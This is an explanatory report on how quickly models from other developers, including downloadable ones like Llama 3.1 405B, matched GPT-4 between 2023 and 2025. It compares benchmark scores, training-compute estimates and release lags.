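# How quickly GPT-4-level AI spread beyond the leading laboratories, 2023 to 2025

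## GPT-4 and how a lag behind it is measured

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. It was then the most capable model open to the public, and for about a year no other developer clearly matched it. The research institute Epoch AI compares models on a common scale, and its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time at the top of that scale as a record.

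By the end of 2024, several American and Chinese companies had models about as good as GPT-4, and anyone with enough hardware could download some of them. How long this took is some of the better evidence on how soon others can match one company's new AI capability, a question governments care about. But the measured lag varies by months depending on the test, the version of GPT-4 and the start date.

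### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

OpenAI's technical report presented GPT-4 mainly through exam results. The most famous was from a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, where OpenAI placed GPT-4 in around the top 10% of candidates. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists scores of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. But GPT-4 got only about 1% of the answers right on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

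The percentile claimed for GPT-4 on the bar exam now looks too high. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traces it to charts from February sittings in Illinois, where most candidates had already failed the exam in July. Against first-time candidates, the same score falls at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, GPT-4 ranks slightly below the middle. These estimates assume that human scores follow a bell curve, but the downward correction is hard to dispute. It matters less for comparing models with each other, because a rival has caught up when it earns the same score under the same conditions, however that score ranks among humans.

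OpenAI withheld nearly everything about how it had built the model. Citing competition and safety, it gave no figures for the model's size, the chips, the training data or the amount of computation. That last quantity, training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, and outsiders usually estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

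Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 8.4e23 FLOP (8.4 × 10²³). For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters are counted. A second method multiplies the chip-hours used in training by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed achieved. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, and Epoch AI assumes a share of 40%, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP, within about a tenth of the first estimate.

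Neither method has reliable inputs for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1e25 FLOP, about 26 times its figure for Llama 2, with a 90% interval from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25. Epoch AI calls this estimate rough and notes that it had much less information than for most other models. The top of the interval is more than five times the bottom, and every comparison with GPT-4's compute is subject to the same uncertainty. A later model trained with 2.1e24 FLOP used a tenth of GPT-4's compute on the central estimate, but the true share could be a quarter or a twentieth.

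### Using, downloading and building

GPT-4 is a closed model. OpenAI kept its parameters ("weights") on its own servers, and outsiders could use it through ChatGPT or through an API, a connection that lets other software send it questions. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run. Its licence may still forbid some uses, though such terms constrain a company more than a government already under sanctions. Epoch AI's tables separate unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial licences.

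A capability can therefore reach a new actor in three ways. The easiest is to use somebody else's service, which takes little more than an account but lasts only as long as the provider allows. According to OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 became unavailable through the API on 26 March 2026. The second way is to download a model, which takes enough hardware to run it but no knowledge of how to train one, and nobody can recall the file afterwards. The third is to build a model, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. Only this third way shows that the actor might go further without help. Diffusion covers all three, so the statement that a country "has" GPT-4-level AI is unclear unless it specifies which one is meant.

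### Lag and gap

Saying that one developer is "behind" another can mean a lag in time or a gap in scores. Suppose developer A releases a model that scores 60 on some test in January and one that scores 75 in October, when developer B first reaches 60. B's lag at the level of 60 is nine months, and the gap in October is 15 points. Had A released nothing after January, the gap in October would be zero, but the lag would still be nine months. The gap depends on what the leader has done recently, while the lag at a given level is fixed once the follower reaches it. Epoch AI reports both when it compares open-weight models with the closed frontier, meaning the most capable closed models of the day. Since January 2026, it has put the averages at four months and 8 points on its index.

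Lags are also imprecise, because developers release models every few months and a new one often exceeds the level being measured. If B's October model had scored 70, B could probably have reached 60 earlier, and the nine months would be an upper limit on how long B needed.

### Three ways to turn a model into a number

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. A model's score is the percentage it gets right. Epoch AI gave many models the same instruction, to reason step by step and finish with a letter in a fixed format, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%. Guessing scores 25%, so little of GPT-4's score reflects knowledge. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that crude assumption, GPT-4 knew about 11% of the answers, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI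 model from May 2024 that scored 49%, knew about 32%. The 16-point difference in raw score therefore corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in the share of answers known.

GPQA Diamond is a poor way to tell which models had just caught up with GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded a standard deviation of about 3 points for GPT-4's result, so a rival that scored 36% may be no better. Formatting errors can also lower a score. Mistral 7B, a small French model, got 14%, well below the guessing rate, most likely because it often failed to give its answer in the required form. The test covers only science questions with short answers, so it leaves out programming and long tasks. Its questions are also public, so they can leak into a later model's training data.

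Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to start in 2023, rates models by users' votes. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Each rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%. The Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, and it covers whatever people choose to ask. But it measures what voters like, and they can reward a longer or friendlier answer over a more accurate one. On an easy request, two models of quite different ability may also look the same.

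The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. Its basis is the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers still need comparable marks. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation:

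expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the recorded results at once, and gives a 90% interval for each model. The index includes only models with at least four benchmark results that are neither very high nor very low. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

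The choice of benchmark matters for a model as old as GPT-4, as two of Epoch AI's examples show. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 122, the formula predicts about 13% on WeirdML and less than 1% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore almost no use for identifying who had reached GPT-4's level, because models near that level all score close to zero.

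In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that every benchmark suits only the models of its era and that applying one set to all models is a mistake. They therefore score the GPT-4 period separately, on four tests from that time. This is a reasonable way to determine who matched GPT-4, but it does not allow a comparison of GPT-4 with models from 2026. A common scale does, provided one trusts the statistical links between old tests and new ones.

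The ECI has weaknesses that affect how it measures lags. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. A specialised model can excel at its own work and still get a low score. The index also leaves out ratings like Chatbot Arena's because it requires scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change without the model being retested.

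### Which GPT-4?

That last point affects GPT-4 itself. OpenAI sold several models under the name. In an earlier release of Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version scored 126.0 (interval 121.5 to 134.0) and the June 2023 version scored 121.8 (interval 119.1 to 125.7). The intervals overlap, so the data did not show whether the two versions differed. Epoch AI now puts them at 122 and 120. The table gives the newer index scores, from the March page and Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)*, *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* and *GPT-4o (May 2024)*.

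| Version | Release | ECI | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 122 | 36% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 June 2023 | 120 | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 25 January 2024 | 125 | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 April 2024 | 126 | 47% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13 May 2024 | 128 | 49% |

The GPQA Diamond figure for GPT-4o comes from Epoch AI's older table, which lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 33%, while Epoch's current page lists it at 31%. A difference of two points either way is to be expected between runs. The gain from the 2023 versions to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o is larger and shows clearly on GPQA Diamond.

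When the ECI was new, Epoch AI observed that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By that estimate, the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 could complete tasks of similar length, and GPT-4o could complete tasks about twice as long.

A claim that a model "matches GPT-4" can mislead if the developer doesn't specify which version. If a rival released a model in July 2024 exactly as good as the April 2024 Turbo, it would be three months behind that Turbo. The release would also come sixteen months after the original GPT-4, but the rival might have passed that level earlier with another model. The choice between the March and June 2023 versions also matters when a rival's score is close to GPT-4's. The June version now ties on the ECI with Mistral Large and Claude 3 Sonnet, both from early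 2024, while the March version scores two points higher.

New tests will not easily resolve this. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, along with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the first version of GPT-4o, and its later list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes these models. Some customers may be able to arrange private access to a retired model, but most researchers will have to rely on existing scores.

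### When the clock starts

The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, seven months before its release. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the two, which points to 8 August. OpenAI spent that time testing and changing the model. It brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, trained the model further to refuse harmful requests, and was still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

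Counting from release leaves out the time between finishing training and releasing the model. The lag between the two ends of training equals the lag between releases, plus OpenAI's delay before release, minus the rival's. If a developer released an equal model twelve months after GPT-4 and only one month after finishing training, it would be a year behind counted from release, but about eighteen months behind counted from the end of training. If it had finished earlier and spent seven months on testing, as OpenAI did, both methods would give a year. Counting from release therefore makes a developer that skips safety testing seem to have caught up faster than it did in the laboratory.

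Training dates would be better than release dates for judging how hard GPT-4 was to reproduce, but few developers publish them. Release dates are public for every model. They also fit the scores, which are for the versions OpenAI released, not for what it had in August 2022. And they mark when outsiders could first use the model, study its answers and see that such a model was possible.

"GPT-4-level" here means scoring about as well as the original 2023 GPT-4 on a named test, with the March or June version specified where the two differ. Lags run from 14 March 2023 to the rival's release unless another starting point is given. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are named separately.

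## Claude 3, Gemini and Mistral Large: rival companies catch up in early 2024

Between 15 February and 7 March 2024, Google, the French start-up Mistral AI, Anthropic and the American company Inflection AI each released a model in roughly the same class as GPT-4. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, judged that GPT-4 had had no rival a month earlier. The four models came out eleven to twelve months after GPT-4. All were closed, so outsiders had more services to choose from but could not download the models themselves.

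### Google and Anthropic

Google was the first to claim to have overtaken GPT-4. It announced Gemini Ultra in early December 2023 and opened it to subscribers two months later. The paper *Gemini* reports record scores on 30 of 32 benchmarks, including 90.0% on MMLU, where OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. But the two figures came from different procedures. For the 90.0%, Ultra reasoned through each question many times. If enough attempts agreed, Google took the consensus answer, and otherwise it took the answer Ultra gave without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 87.3% when Google tested it in a similar way. Under the usual procedure, in which the model sees five solved examples and answers once, Ultra scored 83.7%, almost three points below GPT-4's 86.4%.

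Most of the other margins were small. Ultra led by 53.2% to 52.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 74.9% to 73.9% on a programming test that Google had kept off the web. Google also showed that small changes in training and prompting could shift such scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Ultra scored 87.8% to GPT-4's 95.3%. After Ultra received a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test, and with one solved example in the prompt instead of ten, it scored 96.0% to GPT-4's 92.3%. Overall, the figures suggest that Ultra roughly matched the original GPT-4. The announcement was also criticized for its demonstration video, which the blogger Zvi called fake in *Gemini 1.0* (2023).

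Gemini 1.5 Pro followed on 15 February 2024. Its main novelty was that it could take in a million tokens at once, nearly eight times as many as GPT-4 Turbo. Google reported that it scored below the original GPT-4 on MMLU (81.9%) and above it on MATH (58.5%). There is little independent evidence on the February version. Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb 2024)* lists an MMLU score of 83% and no index score. Fuller results are available for the version released on 14 May, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)* gives it 125 on the ECI, three points above the March 2023 GPT-4. The lag behind GPT-4 is therefore eleven months on Google's figures and fourteen on the ECI.

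The case for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic announced on 4 March 2024, is stronger. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU (86.8% to 86.4%) and much higher on HumanEval, a programming test (84.9% to 67.0%), and on GPQA Diamond (50.4% to 35.7%). Most of the GPT-4 figures date from March 2023, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that researchers had measured higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is therefore fair for the original GPT-4, but not for what OpenAI was selling when Claude 3 was announced.

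Epoch AI's own tests largely confirm Anthropic's GPQA Diamond result for Claude 3 Opus, with scores of 48% in an older run and 47% on the current page. Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Opus* also gives the model an ECI of 126, four points above the original GPT-4. But Claude 3 Opus does worse than the original GPT-4 on a measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate is just under four minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 5 minutes 22 seconds for the original GPT-4.

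Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. It dates Opus to 29 February 2024, four days before the model was announced. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. But the 352-day figure rests on an older, higher index score for GPT-4. On the newer scores, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of January 2024, which scored 125, overtook the original GPT-4 five weeks before Opus came out. Opus was still the first model from another company to take the top place, by one point.

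### The Chatbot Arena change of March 2024

Three weeks after the Claude 3 announcement, Opus also took first place on Chatbot Arena from GPT-4, which had held it since the ranking began. Jeffrey (2024), in *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*, reports ratings of 1253 for Opus and 1251 for GPT-4 after the update of 26 March 2024. With a two-point lead, voters should prefer Opus about 50.3% of the time. The margin of error was larger than two points, so Jeffrey describes the result as a three-way tie between Opus and two versions of GPT-4.

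Those two versions were previews of GPT-4 Turbo, so Opus had matched an improved GPT-4 in the Arena, which was harder than matching the 2023 original. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model of that generation, ranked seventh, and the Arena's organisers described it as reaching GPT-4's level in users' votes. But Haiku was weaker at hard mathematics. It solved 13% of the most difficult MATH problems in Epoch AI's tests, compared with 21% for the June 2023 GPT-4.

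In *The king is dead*, Willison (2024) was glad that the best available models now came from a company other than OpenAI, but added that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". GPT-4-level models did not become cheaper at first. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (Willison, 2024) lists Claude 3 Opus at $75 per million output tokens and GPT-4 Turbo at $30.

The same companies took much less time to catch up with GPT-4o. In October 2024, five months after GPT-4o's release, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI* report found that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had equalled it or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, notes that OpenAI still led on reasoning tasks, thanks to its new o1 model.

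### Mistral and Inflection

Mistral AI was a less obvious candidate to match GPT-4 than Google or Anthropic. According to Verdict (2024), it was about nine months old when it released Mistral Large on 26 February 2024, so it was founded after GPT-4's release.

Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million on training Mistral Large. Epoch AI converts that into training compute by assuming a rental price of €1.90 an hour for an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. At that price, €20 million buys about 10.5 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, they performed about 1.1e25 FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4. This calculation is rough because €20 million is an upper limit and the rental price comes from a single provider. If Mistral spent €15 million, the result would be 8.4e24 FLOP. The training cost also presumably excludes salaries and earlier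 experiments, so it understates the cost of setting up such a company.

Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) called Mistral Large the second-best model generally available through an API, after GPT-4. This is broadly consistent with its index ranking in Epoch AI's *Mistral Large*, which was third at its release, behind two versions of GPT-4. The claim that it matched GPT-4 rests largely on GPQA Diamond, where Mistral Large scored 34% and the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 33% in Epoch AI's older run.

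| Model | GPQA Diamond, older run | GPQA Diamond, current page | MMLU | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 31% | 82% | 120 |
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 35% | 35% | 79% | 117 |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 34% | 39% | 69% | 120 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 48% | 47% | 85% | 126 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 45% | 46% | 86% | 125 |

The one-point difference between Mistral Large and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus is too large for that. After the earlier correction for guessing, Mistral Large answered about 12% of the questions correctly, close to GPT-4's share, and Opus answered 31% correctly.

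A tie with GPT-4 on this test is weak evidence of parity. Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, scored 35%. But it solved only 10% of the hardest MATH problems, half as many as GPT-4, and it is three points lower on the ECI. Treating the tie as parity would shorten the lag from a year to four months.

Mistral Large does better than Claude 2 on the other evidence. It solved 24% of the hardest MATH problems, about as many as GPT-4. Its low MMLU score of 69% is suspect, because Epoch AI lists 71% for Mixtral 8x7B, an older and smaller Mistral model that does worse than Mistral Large on every other test where both have scores. The two MMLU results may well come from different test conditions. On balance, Mistral Large matched the June 2023 GPT-4 after a little less than a year and was perhaps slightly weaker than the March version. It was clearly weaker than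 Claude 3 Opus and the version of GPT-4 Turbo available at the time.

The evidence for Inflection-2.5, released on 7 March 2024, is thinner. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reports more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute, so even the company did not claim that its model equalled GPT-4. The compute figure is hard to check because OpenAI had never published GPT-4's training compute. Willison (2024), in *Inflection-2.5*, remarked that he had not known it was public. Two weeks after the release, Microsoft took over much of Inflection in what Willison called a sort of acquisition, and he thought further models were unlikely.

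### What the rivals had in common

These companies all had substantial resources or outside support. Google trained Gemini Ultra on a large fleet of its own chips, spread over several data centres. Anthropic had funding from Google and Amazon and trained Claude 3 on hardware from both. Inflection thanked two cloud providers, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, for their support.

Mistral's partnership with Microsoft mattered less for Mistral Large, because the model was already finished when the two companies announced the deal on the day of its release. SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024) reports that the deal included a €15 million investment and access to Azure's supercomputers. But Mistral was already well funded before the deal, and it could rent or buy advanced chips without restriction.

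The companies also had experienced people. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had co-founded DeepMind. They already knew much of what a newcomer would have had to learn by trial and error.

This makes the group a poor guide to how soon a more distant actor could build an equal model. Their lag of about a year is better read as the time skilled teams need when nobody obstructs them. The €20 million Mistral spent is a small sum for almost any government, and nine months was long enough to build the organisation. But that money bought the equivalent of nearly 5,000 H100s running for three months, and Mistral had engineers who knew how to use them. A government that cannot buy or rent those chips, or attract those engineers, gains little from the low price.

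### Models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP

Another measure of the spread is the number of models trained at about GPT-4's scale. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, a threshold also used in the EU's AI Act. It reviewed recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware to train such models, including Google, Meta and ByteDance. To find lesser-known developers, it searched benchmark rankings, including two focused on Chinese models, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It did not count modified versions of the same model separately.

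GPT-4 was the first model on the list. Only three others date from 2023: Inflection-2, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra. The other 29 followed in the next eighteen months.

| Country | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Meta (2), xAI (2), Inflection (2), Nvidia (1) |
| China | 4 | Zhipu AI (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) |
| France | 2 | Mistral AI (2) |
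| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco (1) |

All the rivals of early 2024 are on the list, with estimates from 1.0e25 for Inflection-2.5 to 5.0e25 for Gemini Ultra. This suggests that the first companies to catch up did so by training on roughly OpenAI's scale, but the argument is partly circular. Anthropic and Google published no compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Epoch AI inferred 1.6e25 for each from its benchmark scores. With this method, a model that scores like GPT-4 will usually seem to have needed similar compute. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, it gave more than four times the true figure.

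The total of 33 is uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it. The count is also based on training compute rather than the quality of the model, so it misses any developer that reached GPT-4's level with less compute. It covers only models that their developers have disclosed, so a country missing from the list could still have a secret programme.

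## Llama 3.1: a GPT-4-level model anyone can download

Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection caught up with GPT-4 in early 2024 with models they kept on their own servers. On 23 July 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download for free and which outscored the original GPT-4 on most tests. Smaller downloadable models had already matched GPT-4 on some tests in April, so the lag behind GPT-4 was 13 to 16 months, depending on which models are counted.

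### From Llama 2 to Llama 3 70B

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023 for non-commercial use only, and according to *LLaMa*, a page of Andy Matuschak's notes, the weights leaked almost immediately. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for download with fewer restrictions. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, the same as guessing, and about nine points below the June 2023 GPT-4 on the ECI, so Cloutier and colleagues are generous in calling it the first open model to approach the frontier.

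Mistral AI then released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 and Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, both under permissive licences. Both models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so training takes less compute than the model's full size would suggest. One day after Mixtral 8x22B, Meta released Llama 3 70B. It is the same size as the largest Llama 2, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

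The table gives Epoch AI's older GPQA Diamond results with standard deviations, and ECI scores from the earlier release of the index with 90% intervals. The compute figures for GPT-4 and the two Mixtral models are rough estimates.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | ECI, earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 2.1e25 | – | 126.0 (121.5–134.0) |
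| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 June 2023 | 2.1e25 | 33% ± 3.3 | 121.8 (119.1–125.7) |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | 8.1e23 | 25% ± 0.6 | 113.1 (109.1–116.8) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 7.7e23 | 29% ± 2.5 | 117.7 (114.6–121.4) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 April 2024 | 2.3e24 | 33% ± 3.4 | 121.2 (114.2–125.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 7.9e24 | 38% ± 3.7 | 122.7 (120.5–126.6) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 51% ± 3.1 | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) |

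On these figures, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B were about as good as the June 2023 GPT-4. But the uncertainty in the difference between two GPQA Diamond scores is about 5 points, so if Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 were equally good, Llama would score five or more points higher about one time in six. The GPQA Diamond scores also don't rule out that Mixtral 8x7B had caught up by December 2023, after only nine months. Other tests make that less likely, since Mixtral 8x7B scored 71% on MMLU, compared with 82% for the June GPT-4, and was four points lower on the ECI.

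*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that no open model was close to the frontier in 2023, but that Llama 3 70B then tied or beat closed models only a few months older, such as Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on several benchmarks. In Epoch AI's current index, Llama 3 70B is about level with Claude 3 Sonnet (121 to 120) but four points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### How Meta built the 405B model

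Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives most of the figures that OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8e25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as for the largest Llama 2. It is also 1.8 times Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, though the interval around that estimate extends to 4.4e25. So the first American open-weight model to clearly beat the original GPT-4 probably took more computation to train than GPT-4 did.

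Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second, or about 40% of its top speed. At that rate, training would take 67 days without a break, or about 26 million chip-hours. That would cost about €50 million at the €1.90 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Mistral Large. The real run presumably took longer, because hardware fails often at this scale. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory.

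Meta wanted a stable training process, so it chose a standard network over a mixture of experts and used relatively simple methods for the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It credits the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to more and better data and to scale. To choose the model's size, Meta trained many small models, each using at most 1e22 FLOP, and measured how the best amount of training text grew with compute. Extrapolating to nearly 4,000 times as much compute gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta used.

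Publishing all this helped other developers as well as users, because a competent team with enough chips could follow much of the recipe, including the mix of training data (50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text). But Meta did not release the data or the training code.

In Meta's own comparison, "GPT-4" is the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than that model on 14 of 16 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on one. It also beat GPT-4o on nine of the 16, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead on most of the best-known ones, including MMLU, MATH and GPQA.

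Llama has to be compared with the original GPT-4 using OpenAI's figures from March 2023. In Matuschak's notes, Llama leads by about two points on MMLU, 88.6% to 86.4%. Llama got that score by reasoning through each question without seeing solved examples, whereas GPT-4 was given five. When Llama was also given five, it scored 87.3%, which reduces its lead to about one point.

Llama 3.1 405B leads GPT-4 by 22 points on the programming test HumanEval, but that lead is weaker evidence of overall ability than it seems. Llama 3.1 8B, a model one-fiftieth the size, also beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, by 72.6% to 67.0%, yet scored no better than chance on GPQA Diamond.

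Epoch AI's tests are better evidence, because one organisation ran them under similar conditions. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six points above the March 2023 GPT-4. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o also scored 128, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. On the hardest MATH problems, Llama scored 45% in an older run, and the current page lists 50%. Both figures are more than twice the June 2023 GPT-4's 21%.

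### The licence and Meta's reasons

Meta released Llama 3.1 under its own licence. Before downloading it, users had to accept a policy that forbade military use and other harmful or illegal uses. In its paper, Meta said it hoped the release would "spur a wave of innovation in the research community" and speed up a responsible path towards artificial general intelligence.

In an open letter the same month, quoted by TIME, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, does not make its living by selling access to models. This business reason probably explains the release better than the hopes in the paper do. OpenAI would have risked much more by publishing GPT-4's weights, because competitors could then have sold its main product.

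### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In November 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published a study of how far open models trailed closed ones. TIME reports that they examined hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the leading open and closed models by benchmark scores and by training compute, which has usually been a good guide to capability. They found that the best open models were about a year behind. Llama 3.1 405B trailed the first version of GPT-4 by 16 months.

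The study's average covers lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The lag on one benchmark is a weak guide to the lag on another. Comparing models by compute would overstate how far Llama 3 70B was behind, because it matched the June 2023 GPT-4 on several tests with less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

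*The Price of Progress* (2025) compares models' scores on GPQA Diamond with the cost of running the test. Open models gave the best results at low and middle prices, and closed models led mainly at the highest prices. A user on a budget might therefore lose little by choosing a model a year behind the best.

Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, finds across 17 benchmarks that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Those figures are for later models, but the difference probably comes from leaked questions and tuning to well-known tests, which could have affected earlier models too. GPQA Diamond, MATH and MMLU are all public, so the dates they give for open models catching up with GPT-4 may be somewhat early.

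### Thirteen months or sixteen

The table dates the moment at which a downloadable model reached GPT-4's level on several measures.

| Measure | GPT-4 version and score | Downloadable model and score | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, older run | June 2023: 33% | Mixtral 8x22B: 33% | 17 April 2024 | 13 months |
| Hardest MATH problems | June 2023: 21% | Llama 3 70B: 22% | 18 April 2024 | 13 months |
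| ECI, current scores | June 2023: 120 | Llama 3 70B: 121 | 18 April 2024 | 13 months |
| ECI, current scores | March 2023: 122 | Llama 3.1 405B: 128 | 23 July 2024 | 16 months |
| MMLU, five examples | March 2023: 86.4% | Llama 3.1 405B: 87.3% | 23 July 2024 | 16 months |
| WeirdML | June 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16 months |

WeirdML asks models to write working programs for 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Each model gets five attempts per run, and its best result counts. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the benchmark's developers find that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4's ability. They used GPT-4's June 2023 version, the earliest available to them that could take in enough text for the test. The lag is 13 months from that version's release and 16 months from GPT-4's original release. Llama 3 70B, which caught up with GPT-4 on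 the science and mathematics tests in April 2024, did not do so on WeirdML.

The choice of GPT-4 version matters most on the ECI, where Llama 3 70B falls between the March and June versions. A difference of one point either way is far too small to settle which model was better. In the earlier release of the index, Llama 3 70B's interval overlapped with those of both GPT-4 versions. Llama 3.1 405B's interval did not overlap with the June version's, but it did overlap with the March version's because Epoch AI had so few results for that version.

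The gap between releases then turns a small difference in scores into a three-month difference in dates. Meta added nothing to its main Llama series between 18 April and 23 July, so no model in the series passed a threshold slightly above Llama 3 70B's score until Llama 3.1, which passed it by a wide margin.

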